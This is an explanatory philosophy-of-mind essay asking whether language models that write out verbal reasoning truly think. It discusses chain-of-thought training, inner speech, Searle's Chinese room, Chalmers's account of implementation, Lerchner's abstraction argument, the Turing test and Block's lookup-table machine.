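# Does a language model that simulates verbal thought actually think, and does it matter how it was trained?

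## What is verbal thought, and what does a language model do when it seems to think in words?

Verbal thought is thinking in words, whether a person speaks them, writes them or runs through them silently. A language model is a neural network, a system of calculations with many adjustable numbers called weights, that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. When someone asks a hard question, many current models first write text that reads like a person working the problem out, then answer. Whether this counts as thinking depends partly on what the model is doing and partly on what "thinking" means.

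### How a model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The list for Apertus 1.0, a Swiss model from 2025, has 131,072 entries (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token on the list, written P(next token | all tokens so far). For example, after "To be or not to", the most likely next token is probably "be" (the example is from Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). A program picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs.

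In a single run, the transformer, the dominant design for language models, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector. An operation called attention first mixes in information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that matter in context. In a text generator, it uses only earlier tokens. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information about the class to the vector for "it". Groups of artificial neurons then transform each vector separately. The vectors at a given layer are the model's internal state at that point, and an ordinary user never sees them. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last vector in the top layer.

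Information in this design moves up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones. A result first computed in the top layer can return to the bottom layer only if the model writes it out as a token, which then becomes input. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps a model can take before it has to output a token.

### How a model learns

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. Apertus 1.0 was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. At each position, a training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in the text, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. This pushes up the sum of log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) over the whole text. The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.7 for a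 probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. During this stage the model always continues from the real text, even after a bad guess, whereas in use it has to continue from its own output, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The resulting model is good at continuing text plausibly but bad at following instructions.

Post-training turns this into something people can use. Apertus 1.5's developers trained it on example prompts with good responses, then rewarded it for answers that a program could check, then trained it on pairs of responses in which one was better than the other. Other developers use a different order. The examples for *Olmo 3* (2025), another fully open model, include synthetic ones with long passages of thinking, so that model had worked reasoning to imitate before it received any rewards.

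A model's chain of thought is the text it writes on the way to its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to produce this text without changing their weights, by putting eight examples with worked steps before the question. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models they tested on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The method helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

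Wei and colleagues also tested some dull explanations for the gain. Perhaps the extra tokens just buy more computation, so they had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps. Perhaps the worked examples just stir up relevant knowledge, so they had the model give its answer first and its reasoning afterwards. Accuracy in both cases was about what it had been with no steps at all. In those models, at least, the gain came from having meaningful steps ahead of the answer. (When they read through 50 chains that had ended in a right answer, 48 were sound and two had got there by luck.)

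Current models write such steps without worked examples in the prompt, because developers now train for it. The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. The Chinese company took a pretrained model, skipped the stage of worked examples, and told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. A program scored each for a correct final answer (1 if right and 0 if wrong, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) and for keeping to the format. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. Each response then received an advantage

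Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

and training made responses with a positive advantage more likely, reasoning and all. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and all 16 keep to the format. The right ones get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6.

During this training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model reviewed its work. The reasoning also switched between English and Chinese. For the version released to users, DeepSeek-AI added thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding thinking and a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. Developers therefore partly decide how much a model's reasoning sounds like a person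 talking to themselves.

Each of the two Apertus 1.5 models can answer with or without a thinking passage, using the same weights. Turning thinking on raises the smaller model's scores on mathematical reasoning by up to 20 points.

### One word problem, from prompt to answer

Wei and colleagues illustrate their method by asking a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt showed only a question and an answer, the model answered 27. When the example also showed the steps, the model wrote out that using 20 apples left 23 − 20 = 3, and that buying 6 more made 3 + 6 = 9.

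When the model has just written "23 − 20 =", the next token should be 3. The text so far doesn't state that result and no calculator is attached, so the layers have to produce it within one run. Once written, the 3 becomes input to later runs like any other token, and the same thing happens again after "3 + 6 =". The model writes only a few short statements and two equations. The unwritten work includes treating "used" as a subtraction and "bought" as an addition, putting the two in order, and computing both results. A model that answers directly has to do all of that before it writes a number, with only the stock words "The answer is" written first.

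*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examines what happens at the equals sign in larger sums than these, using 800 additions of three-digit numbers given to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Before the model had written any of the answer, its internal states at the equals sign clustered by the answer's digits in layer 25, but not in layer 15. These clusters show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) provides causal evidence that separate groups of neurons produce the different digits of a result in parallel. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that, for 36 + 59, one path estimates the rough size of the answer, another works out the last digit,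 and the two combine to give 95. This differs from the way children learn to add at school. For a sum as small as 3 + 6, a model may have memorised the answer.

### Verbal thought in people

The human counterpart of a chain of thought is either thinking aloud or inner speech, the "little voice in the head". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) defines inner speech as a mental phenomenon that is tied to a natural language, such as English or American Sign Language, and often open to introspection. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that it begins as conversation. Small children talk with others, then talk aloud to themselves while they work on a problem, and gradually come to do this silently. The speech often shrinks to fragments as it becomes silent, so inner speech is more than "external speech minus the articulation", as Fernyhough puts it in *Inner Speech*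 (2026).

Philosophers disagree about how inner speech relates to thought. Some hold that it only expresses thoughts that exist apart from it, some that it helps us think, and some that an episode of inner speech can itself be a thought. One can hold more than one of these views. Wade Munroe argues for a strong version of the second view with an example from arithmetic. A person doing a long sum in their head may keep repeating "six" to remember a number they will need later. On the theory of memory that Munroe adopts, the person stores only the sound of the word and has to interpret it again before calculating with it. In that case, the inner speech is an essential part of the reasoning. The written 3 in the apple problem plays a similar role, since a later step has to use it.

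The best-known version of the idea that thought comes before words is the language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out in a 1975 book. The hypothesis is that thinking consists largely of inferences over sentences in an inner code. The code has parts and grammar, but it is not English or any other language that people speak. One argument for it is that people who can think one thought can also think closely related ones. For example, anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise. This is what one would expect if thoughts have separable parts that can swap places. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also lists rival formats for thought, such as images, maps, vectors and plain associations, and notes that many defenders of an inner code, including Fodor, accept that some of these exist alongside it.

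On all of these views, much thinking involves no words. People rotate shapes in their minds and navigate using something like a map. Infants and animals solve problems too. In one test, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups, reveals the empty cup, and watches whether the subject chooses the other. Success looks like reasoning by elimination, but a habit of avoiding empty cups would produce the same result. Fernyhough thinks it likely that some ordinary adults have no inner speech, though current methods probably cannot identify them. If Fodor is right, inference happens outside verbal thought.

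### What "think" can mean

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, said on WBUR's radio series *Brainwaves* that thinking is "not really a scientific term" and that people mean many things by it. Four of those meanings matter here, and even in the apple problem, one can apply when another doesn't.

Someone who says that a system thinks may mean only that it produces a correct result. A pocket calculator does that, and so does a pupil who copies the answer from a neighbour. A language model can also be right for a poor reason, for instance because the test question was in its training text. Millière and Buckner borrow the distinction between performance and competence from cognitive science. Performance on a task is evidence of competence, but further tests can overturn that evidence.

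Thinking can also mean going through a reasoning process, such as getting from 23, 20 and 6 to 9 by steps that support one another. Philosophers disagree widely about how much this requires. Some say the reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion, while others require only that the steps follow a general procedure and do not depend on what the particular premises are about.

Thinking can also mean having states that are about the world, which philosophers call intentionality. For the cook, "3" stands for the apples left in the kitchen. The question about content is whether the token 3, or some vector inside the model, stands for apples, for the number three, or for nothing at all.

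Finally, people may have in mind being conscious of one's thoughts, so that there is something it is like to run through the sum.

Here, the question of whether a language model thinks is about reasoning and content. Nobody disputes that models often produce correct results. Most accounts treat consciousness as a separate matter, because much human reasoning seems to happen without it. Some philosophers hold that only living things are conscious, and a person could agree with them and still accept that a machine reasons. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious, and also a survey in which 67% of American adults credited ChatGPT with at least some consciousness. Neither view settles whether the models reason. But some writers hold that a state truly represents something only if it can figure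 in conscious, deliberate thought, so they don't treat the two questions as separate.

Stating the problem requires two more terms, simulation and instantiation. A simulation of a process reproduces its pattern. For example, a flight simulator responds to its controls as an aircraft would but never leaves the ground. An instantiation of a process is a real case of it, so an aircraft that takes off instantiates flight.

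The first question is then whether a language model that writes out verbal reasoning actually reasons, using states that are about something, or only simulates a person who reasons. If it does reason, the part that reasons could be its layers, its written text, or the loop that joins them.

The second question is about training history, which includes the data and training objectives that shaped the system and the order in which they came. History affects what a model can do, and one may ask whether learning from human text could ever produce a reasoning process. But history might also matter in its own right. Suppose two systems now run the same process, one because it learned to predict human writing and then to earn rewards, the other because of evolution, upbringing and culture. Could one be thinking and the other not, only because their histories differ?

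## Can a simulation of thinking be thinking?

People often object that a language model only simulates someone who reasons, as a flight simulator only simulates flying. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. He imagined a program whose answers nobody could tell from a native speaker's and argued that it would still understand nothing, so his argument doesn't depend on the program making mistakes.

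### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer running the right program literally understands things. (He did not object to weak AI, which uses computers as a tool for studying minds.) His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the answer isn't in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants.

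Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions. They call what he hands back answers, and the rules a program. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and from outside the two sets of answers are equally good, but he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either.

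Searle accepts that machines can think. He holds that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. He considers it an empirical question whether a different chemistry could also produce thought. He denies only that running a program is ever enough by itself. A program handles symbols by their shapes, which alone don't give the symbols meaning, so in his terms it has syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (meaning). When someone types in "2 plus 2" and the computer prints 4, only the user understands what the 4 means.

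Language models fit the Chinese room thought experiment fairly well. A model runs entirely on arithmetic, so a person could in principle do the same calculations by hand. A model with 2 billion weights needs very roughly 4 billion multiplications and additions per token, which would take about 127 years at one per second. The person could produce good Chinese this way without learning any.

Searle had presented the example to several AI researchers, and he answers the replies he heard most often. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and do the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Searle also rejects the suggestion that the man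 would contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He thinks the two would not be remotely alike, since the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand, since one can describe digestion as information processing too.

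Even if the man doesn't understand, it may not follow that nothing in him understands. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers defends the systems reply on this point. He argues that a man who has memorised the program would no more share the mental states of the system he runs than those of an ant that crawled into his skull, because two distinct systems can occupy one body.

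Searle had also called it implausible that a person plus "bits of paper" could understand what the person alone does not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in The New York Review of Books that this phrase makes the system sound like little more than a man, and suggested picturing a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff. Searle replied that the size of the program makes no difference. He is right that size alone doesn't create understanding, but Dennett's comparison still weakens Searle's intuition, because someone who has spent 127 years on a single token is in a poor position to report what the whole calculation amounts to.

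The systems reply offers only the system's good answers as a reason to think it understands, and Searle can fairly say that this begs the question. The Chinese room shows that someone can run a program without understanding what it is about. Both sides need a separate argument about whether anything else in the room understands.

Another reply is to put the computer in a robot, with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that the camera would only send the man more symbols, and he wouldn't know where they came from. Searle also points out that this reply concedes that handling symbols isn't enough.

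The brain-simulator reply is harder to dismiss. Suppose a program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. If the program doesn't understand the story, it is hard to say why the speaker does. Searle responds by replacing the computer with a system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse and a man opens and closes valves according to a rulebook. The system produces the right answers, but Searle finds no understanding in the man or the pipes. He argues that the simulation copies the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce states that are about something.

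But water pipes have causal powers too, since water pushes on valves. Searle must mean that they lack the powers that thinking requires, but he doesn't identify those powers. He says instead that thought is a biological phenomenon, as likely to depend on its particular biochemistry as lactation or photosynthesis. So his argument depends largely on whether thinking is like those processes.

### Rain, sugar and sums

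Near the end of the paper, Searle compares simulated thought with other simulations. He writes that nobody thinks "computer simulations of a five-alarm fire will burn the neighborhood down" or that a simulated rainstorm will "leave us all drenched", and he sees no more reason to suppose that a simulation of understanding understands. In each case, he argues, the mistake would be to confuse simulation with duplication. He adds that nobody expects to get milk or sugar from a computer that simulates lactation or photosynthesis.

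The standard reply is that simulating some things produces the real thing. An early version appears in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (Hofstadter, 1981), a dialogue between three students. Pat, a biology student, insists that a simulation is never the real thing. Sandy, a philosophy student, asks whether computers' calculations are therefore fake. Pat concedes that they are "not exactly fake", since the answers are right, but says that a cash register doesn't understand what it does.

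Sandy then adapts a remark of Dennett's to argue that a lower-level description doesn't rule out a higher-level one. If cash registers can't really calculate because they only spin their gears, then they can't really spin their gears either, because they only follow the laws of physics. People can't calculate either, because they only fire neurons. By this reasoning, there would be no calculations anywhere, and no hurricanes. Sandy's positive argument is that billions of physically different brains all support thinking, so thinking must depend on the pattern rather than the medium.

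A process of this kind is medium-independent, which means its pattern makes it what it is, whatever it runs on. The idea that reasoning is such a process is much older than computers. The philosopher John Haugeland traces it to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that "Reasoning is but reckoning".

Chalmers offers a test for which processes are medium-independent. We change everything about a system except the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, for example by stretching it, moving it, or replacing each small part with something that does the same job. He calls a property that survives all such changes an organizational invariant. Flying isn't one, because a plane on the ground can keep its internal pattern of causes. Being a tube of toothpaste isn't one either. If a property is an organizational invariant, a computer that reproduces the pattern has the property and doesn't merely simulate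 it.

A simulated storm is clearly not a storm, since a storm needs moving air. Sandy argues that simulated people inside the program would find a simulated hurricane wet, but admits that calling it a hurricane is "pretty silly".

A program that only calculates an amount of sugar isn't photosynthesising either, because it doesn't turn carbon dioxide and water into sugar. This case differs slightly from the storm, though, because Searle leaves open whether something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's could photosynthesise. A device that used light to make sugar by another route might therefore count.

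A simulated chess game can be a real one. Two programs that exchange moves are playing chess, even without a physical board or pieces. But a program that replays a famous game isn't playing, because it would produce the same twentieth move whatever had happened on the nineteenth. So whether something is a game depends partly on what the players would have done in other positions.

A simulated sum is also a real sum. Reichert (2026), in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness*, borrows an example from his colleague Shamil Chandaria in which a computer simulates the hardware of a pocket calculator, circuit by circuit. The simulated calculator has no plastic or wires, but anyone can use it to add.

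The last case is a formal proof, in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A reader or a checking program can verify this without knowing who wrote the proof or how they found it. If a program simulating a mathematician writes out a valid proof, the result is an actual proof.

The rainstorm comparison therefore can't settle the matter alone. Reichert writes about consciousness, but his two readings of the comparison also apply to thought. If "simulation" means a fake, then a simulation of thinking isn't thinking by definition, but this assumes the computer is faking, which is the point in dispute. If it means a model of a brain, then the model isn't a brain, but it may still share whatever makes a brain's activity thinking. Equally, the fact that computers can add doesn't show that thinking is like adding.

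### Why a real sum may not involve thinking

A calculator's sum is a real sum, but few people say the calculator thinks. Searle can accept the reply about sums. In the same paper he grants that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", meaning that its states aren't about anything.

A sum, a chess move or a proof is equally real whatever process produced it. Someone can copy a proof, stumble on it by trying every combination of symbols, or work it out by seeing what each step has to achieve, and the proof is the same in each case. A vast table of stored replies could also give correct answers without working anything out. A correct result is therefore evidence of thinking, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced the result.

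However, the calculator has a process as well as a product, because it really does add. So actually carrying out a process that people use in thinking may not be enough for thinking. Searle would say that the calculator, unlike a person, attaches no meaning to the symbols. Another difference is that a person can work out what to calculate. In the apple problem from the previous section, someone with a calculator must read the question, see that using apples calls for a subtraction, and press the right keys. A language model does that part itself, so the calculator is a poor stand-in for it, although this doesn't answer Searle's complaint about meaning.

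Pat raises a related question in Hofstadter's dialogue. If thinking is a certain pattern of activity, how could anyone tell whether the same pattern is occurring inside a computer? Sandy's answer is the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine by text and tries to tell which is which. This is the weakest part of Sandy's case, because the judge sees only the text they produce. Chalmers declines to rely on the test, since a system with no mind might pass it. He looks for the link between computers and minds in their inner workings, so he first needs to say when a physical system is running one computation and not another.

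### When does a physical system run a computation?

Some philosophers have argued that this question has no objective answer. Searle claimed in later work that the molecules of his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine with a fixed list of states. If that were true, a rock would run the same computations as a brain, so running the right computation could not explain why brains think and rocks don't.

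Chalmers's definition is designed to block this. A finite automaton has internal states S, inputs I, outputs O and rules of the form

(S, I) → (S′, O′)

Each rule of the automaton gives the next state and the output for one combination of state and input. A physical system implements the automaton if some mapping f from its physical states, inputs and outputs to the formal ones respects every rule. Suppose a rule takes state S and input I to state S′ and output O′. The mapping respects this rule if, when the system is in a physical state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this reliably causes it to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and produce an output o′ with f(o′) = O′.

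Putnam argues that a rock's exact physical state never repeats between, say, 12:00 and 12:10, so one can go back afterwards and label the states A, B, A, B, or whatever sequence the automaton went through, and the labels will always fit. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) gives a full reply, but the main point is already in the definition. The labels fit only what happened to occur. A rule also covers what *would* have happened if the system had been in another state or received another input, and nothing about the rock makes those conditionals true. Philosophers call this requirement supporting counterfactuals.

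This requirement is very hard to meet for complicated computations. Chalmers considers a system with 1,000 parts, each of which can take 10 values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, and each needs its own correct transition. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states meets all these conditions at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so the wall is very unlikely to be running WordStar.

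In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open physical system implements the *trace* of a program's run, the series of states that the program actually passes through. One might find it odd if possibilities that never came up made a difference to someone's conscious experience. But such possibilities do seem to be part of reasoning. A pupil who writes 3 after "23 − 20 =" but would have written 3 whatever the numbers were has not subtracted, just as there was no chess in the replay.

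Chalmers uses this definition to answer Searle's point about syntax. A program is a purely syntactic set of symbols, but a computer running it is a physical thing in which "circuits and voltages push each other around", much as neurons do. If brains have meaningful states because of their causal organisation, a computer could have them for the same reason. He admits that how brains or computers come to have meaning is still a substantial question.

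The rest of his case depends on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. On this view, any system with the same causal pattern as a mind that believes and learns also believes and learns. (Chalmers argues separately that conscious experience, too, is preserved in any system with the same causal organization.) He makes an exception for states that depend partly on the surroundings, such as knowledge. Nobody can know that it is raining when it isn't, whatever is going on in their head. For these states, he claims only that the right computation contributes as much as a brain would.

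Searle rejects the functionalist premise, and so does the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *The causal topography of cognition* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers, Harnad holds that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. However, he ties cognition to feeling. Someone who doesn't could agree with Chalmers that a computer simulating arithmetic is doing arithmetic, while agreeing with Harnad that a computer simulating pain doesn't feel it.

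*Are We Sims?* (Beisbart 2014) raises a problem even for people who think that structure is what matters: an ordinary computer that simulates a brain may not have the brain's structure. Claus Beisbart shows that the computer's states can correspond to the brain's states and follow one another in the right order, but the parts of its hardware don't interact the way neurons do. He also thinks it unreasonable to infer that a computer is conscious just because it simulates a brain and not, say, a galaxy. Chalmers would look for the structure at another level. In a Chinese room with one slip of paper per neuron, he says, the slips affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons, even if a single person moves them all. It is hard to say whether parts that affect each other only through a shared processor really interact, but a special-purpose chip wired like a brain would avoid the question.

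Chalmers's argument is about a system that reproduces a brain's causal organisation in fine detail, which a transformer doesn't do. If he is right, being a computer doesn't prevent a system from thinking, but it doesn't follow that any particular language model thinks. Anyone who claims that one does has to show that it shares, at a coarser level, the organisation that makes a process reasoning.

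### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind argues that a computation cannot be a fact about a machine. The paper is mainly about consciousness, but it bears on thought because Lerchner holds that concepts depend on experience.

He begins with the same account of implementation. The laws of physics take a machine from physical state p to p′, and the rules of a computation take it from abstract state A to A′. The machine implements the computation if a mapping f from physical to abstract states gives f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′. In a calculator, p might be a pattern of voltages, A the problem 23 − 20, p′ a later pattern, and A′ the number 3.

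Lerchner then asks where A and f come from. He says A is a concept. A creature forms the concept of red, for example, by experiencing many red things and extracting what they have in common. A program that sorts data into clusters may find a dense region in a space of numbers, but he doesn't count that region as a concept without an experience of red to anchor it. He concludes that A exists only in a creature that has experiences.

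He argues that the machine also lacks the mapping f. Voltages vary continuously, so the difference between 2.0 and 2.1 volts is physically real, and the two count as the same symbol only because someone treats them as the same. He calls this alphabetization, and the being who does it the mapmaker. He accepts that a circuit can settle into stable states without help, but holds that nothing in the physics assigns those states to symbols. For example, a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages could be playing a melody, playing it backwards, or listing share prices, depending on the key someone applies. He concludes that computation presupposes an experiencing mapmaker and so can't produce one, and that the correct order is physics, then consciousness, then concepts, then computation.

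Lerchner then distinguishes vehicle causality, in which a symbol's physical properties cause an effect, from content causality, in which its meaning does. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would do the same if the symbol meant nothing. A simulation moves physical symbols around so that they track the relations between concepts, whereas an instantiation reproduces the physical dynamics of the process itself. He notes that a graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making any glucose.

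He concludes from this that thinking is "not based on algorithmic processing of empty symbols". Thinking combines concepts that are physically part of the thinker, as when someone imagines a flying red whale by putting together concepts such as "red" and "whale". He argues that AI follows the rules for combining concepts but lacks the concepts themselves, and that cameras and robot arms don't change this, because the controller still works on numbers. He doesn't restrict thought or experience to living things, though. He thinks an artificial system with the right physical make-up could be conscious, but not because of its program.

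One can accept much of this and still deny that computation needs a mapmaker. Chalmers's definition requires only that a suitable mapping exist, whether or not anyone has it in mind. Two trees can have the same number of branches before anyone counts them. The melody example is also unusually easy to reinterpret, because the device has no inputs and goes through only one series of states. Chalmers makes the same criticism of Putnam's rock. Far fewer interpretations fit a device that has to respond correctly to many different inputs.

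Usually, however, more than one interpretation still fits. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high stands for 1, but OR if high stands for 0. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir discusses cases in which a single system implements several automata at once, and asks whether theories of implementation other than Chalmers's can avoid them. Shagrir had argued earlier that such cases undermine the claim that the right computation is sufficient for a mind. Lerchner is therefore right that physics doesn't determine what a symbol stands for. But the gate's output is high only when both inputs are, however we interpret it. If reasoning depends on patterns like this, it doesn't need a mapmaker. If it depends on what the symbols are about, functionalists need to explain where that content comes from, and the pattern inside the gate doesn't explain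 it.

The argument from vehicle causality has difficulty accounting for brains. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* explains that a neuron fires when incoming signals meet certain physical criteria, which depend on how the neuron is connected. The meaning of the signals isn't one of those criteria. If crossing a threshold rules out thought in a chip, it seems to rule out thought in the cook who is counting apples. Lerchner can reply that the cook's experience is itself a physical state with physical effects, while the chip's symbols have meaning only for its users. But he set out to prove that difference, and the point about thresholds gives no extra reason to accept it to someone who doesn't already.

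Lerchner's argument depends mostly on the claim that a concept must be based on experience. This is fairly plausible for "red", but less so for "prime number" or "inflation", which people can reason about without any experience that all the instances share. A defender could reply that such concepts build on simpler ones that do come from experience, but would still need to show that a system without experience can't have states that are about anything. Without that further step, the argument gives a stronger reason to doubt that computation alone produces consciousness than to doubt that a language model can reason.

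### Simulated reasoning as a limited form of reasoning

Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026) that a model can reason without understanding what it reasons about. Kempt is an ethicist at RWTH Aachen University, and Lavie works on language technology at Carnegie Mellon University. They take reasoning to be the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they think it can be purely behavioural. Models learn to imitate people thinking aloud, then use what they have written to try out approaches, find errors and improve the answer. Kempt and Lavie conclude that this simulation is itself reasoning, though only a part of what human reasoning includes.

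They contrast this with the popular description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which string likely words together without understanding them. They think the description suited earlier models, but a parrot doesn't learn from its own utterances. They also point out that much human reasoning is less impressive than philosophers' examples of it. Children learn to reason partly by imitating others, and adults use shortcuts whose principles they have never grasped. Someone who divides fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying may have no idea why it works, but we don't usually deny that they are reasoning.

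The two concede that the models have no understanding in the full sense, no common sense, and no grounding, meaning no connection between words and the world through perception and experience. They call the resulting reasoning "fundamentally different" from ours, and brittle because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They don't rule out that the written steps express a similar underlying reasoning process, but say there is limited reason to believe it.

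So Kempt and Lavie agree with Searle that the models don't understand, but disagree with him about whether reasoning requires understanding. This is partly a disagreement about the word "reasoning", but the definition matters, because if reasoning is purely behaviour, the table of stored replies would reason too. The phrase "one's own intellectual capacity" seems meant to exclude such cases, but it leaves the capacity undefined. Kempt and Lavie's better criterion is the loop, in which each written step changes what the model does next. This criterion is about process, and a particular model or task could fail to meet it. They cite a finding that meaningless filler tokens can sometimes replace the written reasoning with the same result, although the rows of dots that Wei and colleagues tried gave no such benefit.

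They concede too much when they suggest that models can't carry out valid deductions because a model's output depends on probabilities. A deduction is valid if each line follows from the ones before it, however the writer chose the line, so a model that samples every token from a probability distribution can still write a valid proof. The use of probabilities doesn't settle whether the model wrote a line *because* it followed from the earlier ones.

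## What must happen inside a system for its words to express thought?

Perhaps nothing in particular has to happen inside a system, so long as it can hold a good conversation. That is roughly the idea behind the test Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. In the version people use today, the judge has to tell a person from a machine.

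Turing allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose the imitation game, so losing proves little about whether a machine thinks. He also expected good questions to expose mere repetition, as an oral examiner does with a student who has learned something "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the author of a sonnet why a line has "a summer's day" rather than "a spring day", and the author answers that the second wouldn't scan.

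Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Language models now fool judges much more often than that. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges talk to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. Without those instructions, the figure was 36%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study Tests AI's Ability to Imitate Humans in Conversation*. ELIZA, a 1960s program that spots keywords such as "father" and returns stock remarks, got 23%, while GPT-4o, a vastly more capable system, got 21%.

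The score therefore depends heavily on manner. In one of Turing's examples, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds, and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Whether or not Turing meant it to, the example shows that a machine may have to do worse at arithmetic to pass for a person.

### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test without thinking. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which at least one side's contributions are sensible. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. If the programmers chose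 the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would have given, the machine would talk as sensibly as she does, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

A language model can't be a table of this kind. With a list of 50,000 tokens and conversations 1,000 tokens long, the number of possible strings is 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, and

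log₁₀(50,000¹⁰⁰⁰) = 1,000 × log₁₀ 50,000 ≈ 1,000 × 4.699 = 4,699

so there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ of them. The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, of course, but that doesn't help much. Suppose the judge writes half of the tokens and only ever has two options for the next one. The table still needs replies for 2⁵⁰⁰ conversations, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Training text can't fill the gap either, since the 15 trillion tokens behind Apertus 1.0 contain at most 15 trillion different passages of 1,000 tokens. Almost every long conversation is new, and the model has to compute its replies from something incomparably smaller than the table. In other words, it has to compress what it learned.

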